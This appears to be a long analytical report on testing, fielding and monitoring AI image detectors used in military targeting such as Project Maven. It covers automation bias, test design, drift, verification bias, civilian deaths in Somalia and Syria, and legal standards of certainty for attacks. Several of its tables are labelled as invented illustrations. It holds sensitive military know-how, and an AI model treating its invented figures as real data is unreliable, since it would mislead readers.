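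Seeded errors are mistakes that a supervisor puts among the machine's reports to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage. People check less when an aid is always accurate, so there is reason to expect seeding to help, but none of the experiments described here tried it. Seeding is more clearly useful for measuring how often reviewers accept errors. If a reviewer accepts 5 of 50 seeded errors, the best estimate of the acceptance rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. Training and exercises are the safest places for seeded errors, because the software must remove every seeded report before it can reach anyone who might act on it.

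Training probably helps, but the West Point results don't prove it. Cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and did better in practice. But once Kahn and colleagues controlled for group, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may explain the difference, such as their military training or the kind of person who applies to West Point. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. If the same pattern holds for one person who is learning, a little instruction could even backfire. The Patriot crews had plenty of training, but it was the wrong sort. Practice with a machine that is sometimes wrong seems more promising than a lecture on its features.

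Explanations have the most mixed record. Dzindolet and colleagues found that telling people why an aid might err restored their trust in it and increased their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed later work. According to the West Point paper's summary of that review, the most effective designs get people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust. For a detector, a link to a second image of the same object may therefore be more useful than a coloured overlay of the pixels that most influenced the network.

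### A protocol for testing the pair

The test compares analysts alone, the detector alone and analysts with the detector, all on the same imagery. Running the detector alone takes almost no effort. For the other two conditions, the tester divides the images into two equal sets. One group of analysts examines the first set with the detector and the second without it, and another group does the reverse, so that nobody sees an image twice and differences in skill roughly cancel out. Both groups get as much time per square kilometre as they would have on operations.

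People and software must be scored on the same scale before their performance can be compared. Turner (1995), in *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, did this when the US Air Force was testing target recognition software on infrared video from low-flying aircraft. He had 12 people search the same video and plotted their hit rate against their number of false alarms, as the engineers did for the software. His measure agreed closely with the standard one from signal detection theory. The people did worse at longer range, and their performance fell off more sharply in humid air. Testers can use such curves to see at which ranges an unaided person is good enough and at which the software can help.

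The mix of targets in the test should resemble the real one, because the observers in Silk's study changed their behaviour to suit the mix they were shown. The test therefore needs long sessions with many empty images, and at the launcher example's middle threshold, about six of every seven boxes the detector draws should be wrong. A short test with tanks in most images would be cheaper, but it would measure how analysts behave when they expect tanks.

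Most of the wrong boxes should be the detector's own, since errors that a programmer invents may be easier to spot. Some kinds of error will be too rare to measure, so the tester adds more of them on purpose:

- boxes and military labels on buses, tractors and decoys;
- tanks in plain view with no box;
- correct boxes with the wrong label, such as a troop carrier marked as a tank;
- friendly vehicles of a type that the enemy also uses.

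The last kind matters to coalitions with members that operate the T-72. In an experiment Bryant describes, people fired on friends more often when a conspicuous feature of the enemy could also belong to a friend. The test also needs cases like the *Vincennes*, in which the detector is right but the scene suggests otherwise. Analysts should know as much about the detector's reliability as they would in their unit, but not how many errors the tester has added or where.

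The results below are invented and use the launcher example, with the analysts' success rates from the calculation above.

| Objects | Number | Reported by detector alone | Nominated by analysts alone | Nominated by analysts with detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Launchers that the detector marks | 180 | 180 | 135 | 171 |
| Launchers that it misses | 20 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Other objects that it marks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 100 |
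| Other objects that it leaves unmarked | 998,800 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Launchers found | | 180 | 145 | 175 |
| Precision | | 15% | 55% | 61% |

The detector is worth having if judged by the last two rows, because analysts who use it find 30 more launchers and make slightly fewer false nominations. The rows above them show the errors it causes. Analysts accept 100 of the objects that the detector wrongly marked, but they would have nominated 30 of those without it, so its boxes caused 70 errors of commission. They also find six fewer of the launchers that the detector missed than unaided analysts do. Without a group of unaided analysts, a tester would have seen 100 wrong acceptances and could not have said how many the detector caused.

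The number of analysts matters as much as the number of images, because people differ widely in caution. If 20 analysts each judge 50 wrong boxes, the test produces 1,000 judgements. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, these give only as much information as about 170 independent judgements, by the formula used earlier for repeated frames of one tank. Adding analysts usually improves the estimate more than giving the same 20 people more boxes. The analysts should be the people who will use the software, and they should be tested again after some weeks with it, since their trust changes as they see it succeed and fail.

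The tester should also repeat the comparison where the detector does badly. Suppose the unit moves to wooded country, where the detector marks only 100 of 200 launchers, and the analysts' success rates stay the same. They would find 125 launchers working alone but only 115 with the detector, and they could not easily tell that the detector had reduced the number they found.

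## Fielding the detector and monitoring it in use

Analysts may not notice when a detector starts to perform poorly, so before it enters service the people responsible for it have to decide where the unit may use it, how they will check for this, and which results will make them switch it off.

### Releasing the detector for named places and uses

A release should name the theatre, the sensor, the object classes and the use. The invented test results given earlier supported a detection rate of 96% on open ground by day, 80% at the edge of a wood at night, and no rate for towns at night, against a requirement of 90%. If the false alarm results were also good enough, the release might allow nominations from open ground by day, allow only cues at the woodland edge at night, and exclude towns at night. The screen should display these limits, because few analysts will look up a test report during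 an operation.

The unit can start with a trial in which the detector runs but analysts work without seeing its output. Testers then compare the detector's findings with the analysts'. This takes a few weeks, but it gives testers a local baseline that they can't easily collect once everyone has started using the detector's output.

Pomales (2025), in *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness*, writes that the plans for a military AI system should specify, among other things, what the system does outside the model's safe bounds, how it logs its activity, how staff will monitor the model to know when to retrain it, how they will replace it, and how users can correct it.

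### Recording and retesting each version

Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes Maven's first use that December, on video from small ScanEagle drones. After a few days the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time. The team revised it six times in about eight days, and the figure rose to about 80%. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the area had more scrub, fewer buildings and different animals than the training video showed.

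In C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018), an officer on the project explained how the software was retrained in use. When it mistook a palm tree for a person, an analyst pressed a button marked "train AI", which saved the video frames from before and after the mistake. People relabelled the frames, the developer retrained the model, and the new version reached the unit in about a day. The officer said the first deployment was in Africa Command, but Government Executive reported that it was in the Middle East.

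Neither account gives the number of objects behind the 80% or indicates whether the team measured it on fresh video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, is less flattering about the first months in Somalia. Special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could help, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were still wrong. The 80% figure and Kraus's account could both be true, because software can identify most real objects correctly and still raise many false alarms.

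The button also collects a biased sample of mistakes. Analysts press it when they see a wrong box, but not when both they and the software miss a tank. Retraining on the reported frames may make the software draw fewer boxes. Suppose an update halves the example detector's 198 false alarms but lowers its detection probability from 90% to 80%. Precision rises from 31% to 45%, so the analysts will probably like the update, even though it doubles missed targets from 10 to 20.

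Testers should run every update on withheld images before it reaches the unit, including images from places where the old version did well. This test takes hours. A new field trial takes much longer, so a reasonable compromise is to release an update that passes this test for cueing only, and to allow nominations after a check in the field. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its 2025 guidebook that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalize from any one test.

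The system also has to store the model version, alarm threshold, score and source image behind each detection, and what the analyst did about it. The version alone is not enough, because two analysts using the same version can get different detections from the same video if they set different thresholds. Maven's early interface let operators choose an algorithm and lower the confidence setting from, say, 80% to 20%. If testers later discover that one version mistakes buses for troop carriers, staff can use the log to find every open target nomination that depended on it.

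### Four signals of drift

Engineers call a change in conditions or performance over time drift. Staff can watch for it by tracking the number of reports, the share that analysts reject, the distribution of scores, and later evidence of what the objects were. The invented figures below show the first two signals for the example detector. In this example, careful analysts accept 95% of the correct reports and 10% of the false ones, while hurried analysts accept half of the false ones.

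| What has happened | Targets the software finds | Reports | Share rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing; the detector works as tested | 90 of 100 | 288 | 63% |
| The detector finds fewer targets and raises more false alarms | 50 of 100 | 288 | 75% |
| Most of the targets have left | 36 of 40 | 235 | 77% |
| Analysts are hurrying | 90 of 100 | 288 | 36% |
| The detector is worse and analysts are hurrying | 50 of 100 | 288 | 42% |

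The number of reports stays at 288 when the detector gets much worse, because new false alarms replace the lost targets. It falls when the enemy leaves, even though the detector is working normally. The rejection rate is about the same in both cases. It is lowest when analysts stop checking properly, which a supervisor could easily mistake for an improvement in the software. An officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." His rejection rate would have been close to zero whether the detections were excellent or he had stopped looking.

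A computer can compare scores with the test results every day without human judgement. A sudden fall in the average score may point to new terrain or a faulty sensor, but the mix of vehicles may also have changed. Steady scores are weak evidence that the detector is working well, as the Air Force's overconfident missile detector showed. An update can also rescale the scores, so each version needs its own baseline.

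Later evidence, such as a closer image or a report from troops on the ground, is the only one of the four that directly measures whether the detector was correct, but it arrives late and covers only some of the detector's reports.

None of these signals reliably measures how many targets the detector misses. To measure misses, a unit can repeat the local test with vehicles at known positions. If the unit uses its own vehicles, the test checks the effects of sensor and terrain better than it checks recognition of enemy vehicles, which may look different. Analysts can also search every part of a random sample of images without seeing the detector's boxes.

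### Why accuracy figures from the field are biased

Suppose a detector produces 1,000 reports in a month, of which 400 are correct. Analysts check the 300 most convincing and find that 240 are correct, but the other 700 go unchecked.

| | Reports | Correct | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Followed up | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Ignored | 700 | 160 | 23% |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

The unit has evidence only for the first row, so it will report that the software is right 80% of the time when the true figure is 40%. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises in medicine because doctors tend to order the definitive test only for patients who already look ill. The 80% fairly describes the detector and the analysts' selection together, but it would mislead another unit that planned to act on every report.

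Analysts can fix this by checking a random sample of the ignored reports. If they examine 100 of the 700 and find 23 correct, they can estimate that about 161 of the 700 were correct and that overall precision was about 40%. The 95% confidence interval for overall precision runs from roughly 35% to 47%, which rules out 80%.

Reviews can also overstate the error rate if staff investigate only after somebody alleges that a strike killed civilians, because those cases will contain an unusually high share of errors.

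### What a damage assessment can confirm

After a strike, analysts compare images of the aim point from before and after. The images can show that the weapon hit the intended spot and destroyed the vehicle there, but often not that the detector had labelled the vehicle correctly, because the strike may have burned away its identifying features. The assessor also starts with the label that justified the strike, so if a lorry was mislabelled as a missile launcher, an entry of "launcher destroyed" may just repeat the mistake. A monitoring programme that counts such entries as correct detections is measuring the weapon's accuracy rather than the detector's.

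A strike near El Buur, Somalia, on 1 April 2018 shows how long such an error can last. According to The Intercept (2019), US Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists", destroyed one vehicle and harmed no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead. Any log that relied on the first assessment would have listed the target as correct for that year. A Pentagon investigation published by The Intercept (2023) found that the people involved had followed standard procedures. It is not publicly known whether Maven had any part in the strike.

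Correcting such records takes people whose job is to look for mistakes, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that it ended its civilian harm mitigation programme in 2025, three years after starting it. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that it also scrapped a records database. These cuts remove evidence that people monitoring a detector would need.

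### Deciding in advance when to suspend it

Staff should write the suspension rules before fielding, when nobody yet depends on the software. The triggers below are invented.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The software finds fewer than 40 of 50 known vehicles in a week | Cues only, until a retest |
| A nominated "military vehicle" proves to be civilian | No nominations of that class until staff have reviewed the log |
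| The unit changes its sensor or leaves the tested terrain | No nominations until a local test |
| The log does not identify the model version | Stop using the software |

The first rule can suspend a good detector by chance. If the true detection probability is 90%, there is about a 1% chance of finding fewer than 40 of the 50 vehicles in a given week, and about a 39% chance of at least one such week in a year. If the probability has fallen to 70%, the rule has a 92% chance of triggering a suspension in the first week. If it has fallen to 80%, the chance is 42% in the first week and 80% within three weeks. A stricter limit would catch these declines sooner but cause more unnecessary suspensions.

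Switching off a flawed detector in the middle of a battle can lead to more deaths than leaving it on, which is a good reason to allow steps short of a full stop, such as returning to cues. The rule should also name the person who can suspend the software and the test it must pass before being restored. If a commander overrides a suspension, the log should record the reason.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, objects that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. According to Hudson, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so pausing the whole system would have disrupted the entire campaign. With a detailed log, staff could instead suspend one model or one object class. Target databases also need their own triggers for a pause, since the Minab school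 strike reportedly stemmed from an outdated record.

### Maven's growth and its speed claims

By May 2018, Maven was working at five or six locations in the Middle East and Africa, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018). The officer quoted there was content to field "an 80 percent capability" with a good user guide and retrain it from the first day. Kraus puts the total for 2018 at more than 60 sites. In May 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted 20,000 active users of its Maven tool. The Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The two user counts cover different products, and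 many people use the Smart System for work other than targeting.

Public evidence of the system's performance mostly concerns speed. In the 18th Airborne Corps's first exercise, in 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open, and passing the target to a Marine missile unit took 743 minutes. By 2024 the same step took less than one minute, a general told C4ISRNET, but a wrong target would be passed on just as quickly.

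The best-known claim, that 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, comes from the same exercises. CSET describes it as "artillery firing efficiency". Breaking Defense reports that the agency's director later said the small team could "match and even exceed" the old cell's performance. The claim compares an exercise with a war, and nobody has published how many of either cell's targets were correctly identified. If two cells each approve 500 targets, they are equally productive, but an error rate of 2% means 10 wrong targets and a rate of 10% means 50.

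Faster software could still improve accuracy. Probasco found that the manual process was full of chances for error, and staff who no longer copy coordinates between systems could spend the time checking images. Whether they do depends on how many targets their commanders expect. Kraus writes that in 2022 the corps used Maven to help pass potential targets to Ukraine, about 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

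### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept jointly published a study of what happened in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that the software had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The first three columns below use figures from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

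| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recorded strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 additional deaths. Software that finds more targets could therefore lead to more civilian deaths even if each strike were as accurate as before.

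The rise in the rate is less certain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. A few strikes with many victims could also raise deaths per strike.

A larger problem is that the rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and the administration loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths without Maven. The "before" period includes some months under the looser rules, and the "after" period includes time when operators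 had disconnected the software, so the split between the periods does not cleanly match either the rule change or the use of Maven.

The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that most of the records from before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Airwars took them over in spring 2019, during the "after" period, and Airwars (2020) reported that its nine-month review had raised the tallies. Closer monitoring from then on might have caught more of the later deaths, although the review also covered earlier years. Africa Command's own count was far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that the command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties, the woman and child at El Buur, from hundreds of actions over more than a decade.

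Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed, and that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions nearly impossible. The study is good evidence against the claim that Maven visibly made strikes in Somalia safer, but it does not show that Maven made them more dangerous. Palantir told the reporters that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". A US drone strike in Kabul in 2021, which did not involve Maven, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team has argued that they would have lived if the military had put AI on drone video sooner. Neither Palantir nor the team member has published a comparison to support these claims.

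To settle the question, the Pentagon would have to release, for each strike, whether a Maven detection contributed, which version produced it, whether a person had already seen the object, what rules applied, who approved the strike and what investigators later found. Researchers could then compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. They would need about 600 strikes in each group, nearly three times the study's total of 217, to reliably detect a rise from 14% to 20% in the share of strikes that harm civilians. According to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, the United States carried out at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia in the first 11 months of 2026, but Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025.

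A quicker test would use recorded video. Two groups of analysts could review footage from past strikes and from targets that commanders rejected, one group with Maven's detections and the other without. This would remove the effect of the changed rules, and the footage could include the Kabul video. The test would not show whether having the software leads commanders to order more strikes.

### The van at Barisha

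The 2019 strike near Barisha, Syria, is one of the few for which a published account links a Maven detection to specific deaths. Shabibi writes that most surveillance was focused on al-Baghdadi's compound when Maven detected the vehicle, which people had missed. Helicopter fire killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and maimed their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat, who says they were driving him home from work.

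The US military says the men were enemy combatants. Its spokesman said in NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) that a helicopter fired warning shots and the van accelerated towards it. After the first hit, he said, the men ran towards the compound without raising their hands, which the forces took as hostile intent. He also said that the men had not opened fire and that the military had found no evidence of weapons. A retired general who had helped lead the campaign against the Islamic State thought that the troops were justified in protecting themselves, but that a driver who heard shots in the dark might well keep going.

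NPR later sued for the military's confidential 2020 report and described it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). According to the report, troops saw the van at 11:26 p.m. near an intersection where they had just fought combatants. It turned towards the compound, with US ground troops 344 metres ahead. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour the driver had two or three seconds to react. A pilot took a second explosion as a sign that the van carried weapons, but the investigators could not determine what had exploded. They apparently never contacted Barakat. An analyst recommended adding any intelligence that identified the men as fighters, but Central Command found no record that anyone did.

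Central Command told NPR that it had nearly finished a second review, which would make a "final determination" of the men's status (*The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians*, 2024). The military never released the results, according to Shabibi.

Maven's contribution remains unclear. NPR's account of the 2020 report describes troops watching the van before the strike but does not mention the software. Maven may have directed their attention to the van. A log of the detection's time, label and model version could show whether it did. If Maven did find the van first, the detection would count as a success under an ordinary accuracy measure, which would not cover the troops' decision, made within about a minute, that the men inside were a threat.

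## How certain the law requires an attacker to be

The law of war sets no percentage for how sure the troops at Barisha had to be that the men in the van were a threat. It forbids attacks on civilians, requires attackers to check their targets, and has a rule for cases of doubt. But lawyers still disagree about how much doubt a commander may accept.

### The rules and the states they bind

Most of these rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States and Israel have not, but customary law still binds them. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they consider them legally required.

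| Rule | In the Protocol | For states outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction: direct attacks only at lawful targets | Articles 48, 51 and 52 | Binding as custom |
| Verification: do everything feasible to check the target | Article 57 | Binding as custom |
| Doubt about a person: treat the person as a civilian | Article 50 | Disputed |
| Doubt about a house, school or similar object: presume that it is not in military use | Article 52 | Disputed, but the United States has accepted it |
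| Weapons review: determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful | Article 36 | Disputed; the United States reviews weapons under its own policy |

An attacker may lawfully target members of the enemy's forces, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A T-72 tank contributes by its nature, which a detector can often recognize in an image. A lorry or a house normally contributes only through its use, such as storing ammunition, which an image may not show.

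Article 57 applies to everyone who plans or decides on an attack, so it covers targeting staff as well as the commander. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. States commonly take the "feasible" checks the article requires to mean those that are practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. An attacker therefore does not have to make every imaginable check, and a mistaken strike is not automatically a breach.

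The presumption that a doubtful object is civilian covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as the school in Minab, where a strike reportedly killed at least 168 people, according to UN special rapporteurs (2026). Vehicles are a harder case. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts argue in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), published on West Point's Articles of War blog, that the presumption does not cover means of transport. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, consider it self-evident that doubt can also prevent an attack on other objects. This disagreement applies to a vehicle detector's reports, but on either view Article 50 protects the people inside a lorry whose status is in doubt.

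Scholars also disagree about whether the doubt rules bind states outside the Protocol. Nasu and Watts call the question unsettled, because states rarely reveal how they choose targets, and a state that has joined the Protocol may be following the treaty rather than custom. Michael Schmitt, in another Articles of War post, considers the rule on persons customary and cites a 2004 judgment of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. He has stronger evidence against the United States for the rule on objects. In 1999 the United States joined a treaty on mines that contains the same presumption, after telling the Senate that the presumption was already customary law for all weapons.

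### How the United States changed its rule on doubt

When the Pentagon first published its Law of War Manual in 2015, it denied that any presumption of civilian status existed. It warned that such a presumption would demand unrealistic certainty in combat and might encourage enemies to hide among civilians. The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, called this a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, but added that the manual represents the department's views and not necessarily those of the whole government.

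Under the revision, commanders may attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith on the available information, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. A new section gives examples of such precautions. According to a footnote, the presumption does not bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat.

Schmitt welcomes the change as consistent with customary law and with how responsible attackers already work. Nasu and Watts object that the Protocol's rules apply only in cases of doubt, while the American presumption applies to every target from the start. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the change could endanger both groups. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, Voss (2023) finds the revisions significant but confusing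 to implement.

The revised rule is fairly clear about unverified detections. If only 15% of a detector's reports are correct, as in the launcher example, a detection is a reason to look at the object, but it can hardly "indicate" that the object is military.

### "Reasonable belief", "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty"

The diplomats who drafted the Protocol did not settle how much doubt rules out an attack. Schmitt and Schauss report that Belgium and Britain proposed treating a person as a civilian until there were reasonable grounds to think that he was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected this and left "doubt" undefined. Armed forces and scholars have since used several standards:

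| Standard | Where it comes from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief | Adil Haque, a legal scholar | The attacker is convinced on reliable evidence that clearly favours a lawful target |
| Reasonable certainty | US forces' definition of positive identification in Afghanistan and Iraq | The proposed target is a legitimate military target |
| Near certainty | US policy from 2013 for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields | The target is correct, and no non-combatant will be killed or injured |
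| No substantial doubt | Britain's military manual | No substantial doubt about the person's status remains after an assessment of the available information |
| A reasonable attacker would proceed | A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare | Any remaining doubt would not make a reasonable attacker hold back |

Near certainty was a policy stricter than the law, because the law permits some incidental civilian deaths in an attack on a lawful target. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, complain that scholars argued over the policy's merits using descriptive casualty trends from Pakistan without studying its effects empirically, so it is hard to tell from the public debate how much a stricter standard helps. Positive identification is a term from rules of engagement, which can also be stricter than the law. Schmitt and Schauss warn that the word "positive" wrongly suggests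 a fixed legal threshold.

None of these standards is a percentage, mainly because lawyers expect the required certainty to depend on the circumstances. A soldier being shot at from a window cannot learn as much about the target as a planner who has a week to watch a building. The revised American manual lists the relevant circumstances as the time and resources reasonably available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage.

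Scholars disagree about how far these circumstances can lower the standard. In Schmitt's view, attackers may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. He would discount that value for the chance that the identification is wrong, that the weapon will miss, and that destroying the target will not have the desired effect. Suppose that a target is 90% likely to be a missile launcher, the weapon has an 80% chance of destroying it, and its destruction has a 50% chance of preventing an attack. Multiplying the three leaves 36% of the full value to weigh against the harm of a mistake. (Schmitt and Schauss use formulas too, but they caution against treating targeting as a mechanical calculation.)

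Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, rejects pure balancing of this kind. He requires a reasonable belief before any weighing begins, so no target is valuable enough to justify attacking something that is probably civilian. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, would replace belief with a preponderance of the evidence, which in civil courts usually means more likely than not. Geoffrey Corn, whose proposal Schmitt and Schauss summarize, borrows four levels of proof from American law:

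| Proposed target | Level of proof |
|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers and military equipment, especially in conventional war | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects normally in civilian use | Probable cause |
| Civilians taking part in the fighting | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Unconventional targets outside active battlefields | Clear and convincing proof |

The balancing approach, like the cost formula for alarm thresholds, could justify attacks on objects that are almost certainly harmless. Haque's minimum prevents this, so it is the better model for strikes based on a detector's reports.

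### The case for a percentage and the replies

None of these scholars proposes a percentage for machine detections, although "preponderance" comes close to one. Brian Cox, a critic of the 2023 revision, objects in Articles of War that a military lawyer cannot usefully tell a commander to presume civilian status if the lawyer cannot say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. According to Arthur van Coller's survey in Articles of War, Corn also thinks the missing standard of proof undermines the presumption. Cox and Corn are asking for a clearer standard, which need not be numerical. A numerical standard is possible for a detector because testers can measure how often its reports are correct.

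A numerical standard would also be easier to audit. Just Security describes an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. They found that one in five strikes killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, and that many of the deaths seemed to result from flawed or outdated intelligence. A force that had promised at least 95% correct identifications and checked a sample of its strikes would have had to confront such errors sooner.

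One reply is that the average accuracy of reports can differ from the chance that a particular report is correct. Suppose 100 reports are checked and 90 are correct. Of the 80 from open desert, 78 are correct, but of the 20 from the edge of a market town, only 12 are. A commander looking at a vehicle beside the market therefore has a 60% chance of being right, even though the average is 90%, and that chance falls further if drone video shows children climbing on the vehicle.

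The same problem is worse when the targets are people. If 95% of the men in a valley were fighters, a man chosen at random would be 95% likely to be one, but an attacker would know nothing about him individually. Haque's test would probably rule out attacking him, because it requires evidence reliable enough to support a belief, not just favourable odds.

If the detector has not been tested in the conditions where it is used, there is also no valid percentage to compare with the standard. Schmitt and van Coller consider a fixed, quantifiable threshold unrealistic in combat, and Schmitt adds that the required certainty should vary with what is at stake. Wrongly identifying an isolated vehicle in the desert as a target may kill its driver, but the same error about an apartment block may kill a hundred people.

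These replies are convincing against a number that would by itself permit an attack, but weaker against a minimum. A force could forbid strikes that rely on a detector unless the whole identification process, including the human checks, had been at least 95% correct in tests under similar conditions. Commanders would still have to judge each target and could demand more certainty where a mistake would kill more people. However, busy staff might treat 95% as permission and stop checking each target carefully. Governments may also dislike making the expected errors explicit, since about 50 of 1,000 targets that each just met a 95% standard would be misidentified.

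### What an independent source adds

An attacker who has only the detector's report can often become much more certain by checking a second source. Suppose that in the launcher example this source, such as an intercepted radio signal, confirms 90% of the real launchers that the software reported and 1.8% of the objects that it mistook for launchers. The second source is then 50 times as likely to confirm a real launcher as a false one.

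| | Reported by the detector | Confirmed by the second source |
|---|---:|---:|
| Launchers | 180 | 162 |
| Other objects | 1,000 | 18 |
| Share correct | 15% | 90% |

The odds multiply as they did when correcting confidence scores. Multiplying odds of 180 to 1,000, or 0.18, by 50 gives 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The second source also fails to confirm 18 real launchers, leaving them among 1,000 unconfirmed reports.

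If the second source just repeats the first, it confirms every report, true or false. The multiplier is then 1 instead of 50, and the probability stays at 15%. This can happen without anyone noticing. For example, an analyst might enter the detector's label in a database and another office might copy the entry into its own report, so the commander sees two reports that appear to be independent.

Partial dependence between the sources also makes confirmed reports less reliable. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 false alarms are long fuel tankers that both sources always misidentify as launchers, and that the second source wrongly confirms 1.8% of the other 900. It then confirms about 116 false alarms and the 162 launchers, so only 58% of the confirmed reports are correct.

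The result also depends on the starting precision. In the quiet region with 20 launchers, confirmation by the same independent source raises the probability from about 2% to only 47%. A checking procedure that meets a "more likely than not" standard in one region can therefore fail it in another.

### Whether faster detection leaves more time to check

Detection software can make an attacker's legal duty more demanding by finding targets sooner. Suppose a launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes, and sending a drone for a second look takes 15. Analysts working without a detector find the launcher after 20 minutes, too late for the second look. If a detector finds it after 5 minutes, there is time for the second look, and Article 57 then requires it unless there is a good military reason to skip it.

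But commanders may use the saved time to attack more targets. If the same staff must check five launchers one after another in those 25 minutes, each gets 5 minutes and none gets a second look. Commanders could argue that the additional targets are part of the circumstances that determine what is feasible. That argument is strong when five launchers are about to fire, but much weaker when the pressure comes from a target quota, because headquarters could make the checks feasible by lowering the quota. Krass stressed that the law does not prevent commanders from "acting at the speed of relevance", but the revised manual still requires feasible precautions at that speed.

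Staff cuts raise a similar question, because what the manual requires depends partly on the resources "reasonably available". According to Turse, an unreleased Pentagon report describes how the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians cut most of its staff while developing an AI assistant to speed up the work. Human Rights Watch (2026) criticizes Defense Secretary Hegseth for removing senior military lawyers and abolishing the "civilian environment teams" meant to limit harm during operations. An officer cannot use a team that has been abolished, but the duty to verify also applies to those who plan attacks, and planners who know that nobody is available to check 500 targets a day can plan to attack fewer.

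### Using a detector with an unknown error rate

Using an untested detector to decide where to look probably breaks no law if people then verify the target by other means. The legal problem arises when attackers treat its reports as evidence. Suppose nobody knows whether the detector's precision is 2% or 60%. After confirmation by the independent source described above, the probability that the target is real could be anywhere from 51% to 99%, so the attacker cannot tell whether the evidence meets even a modest standard.

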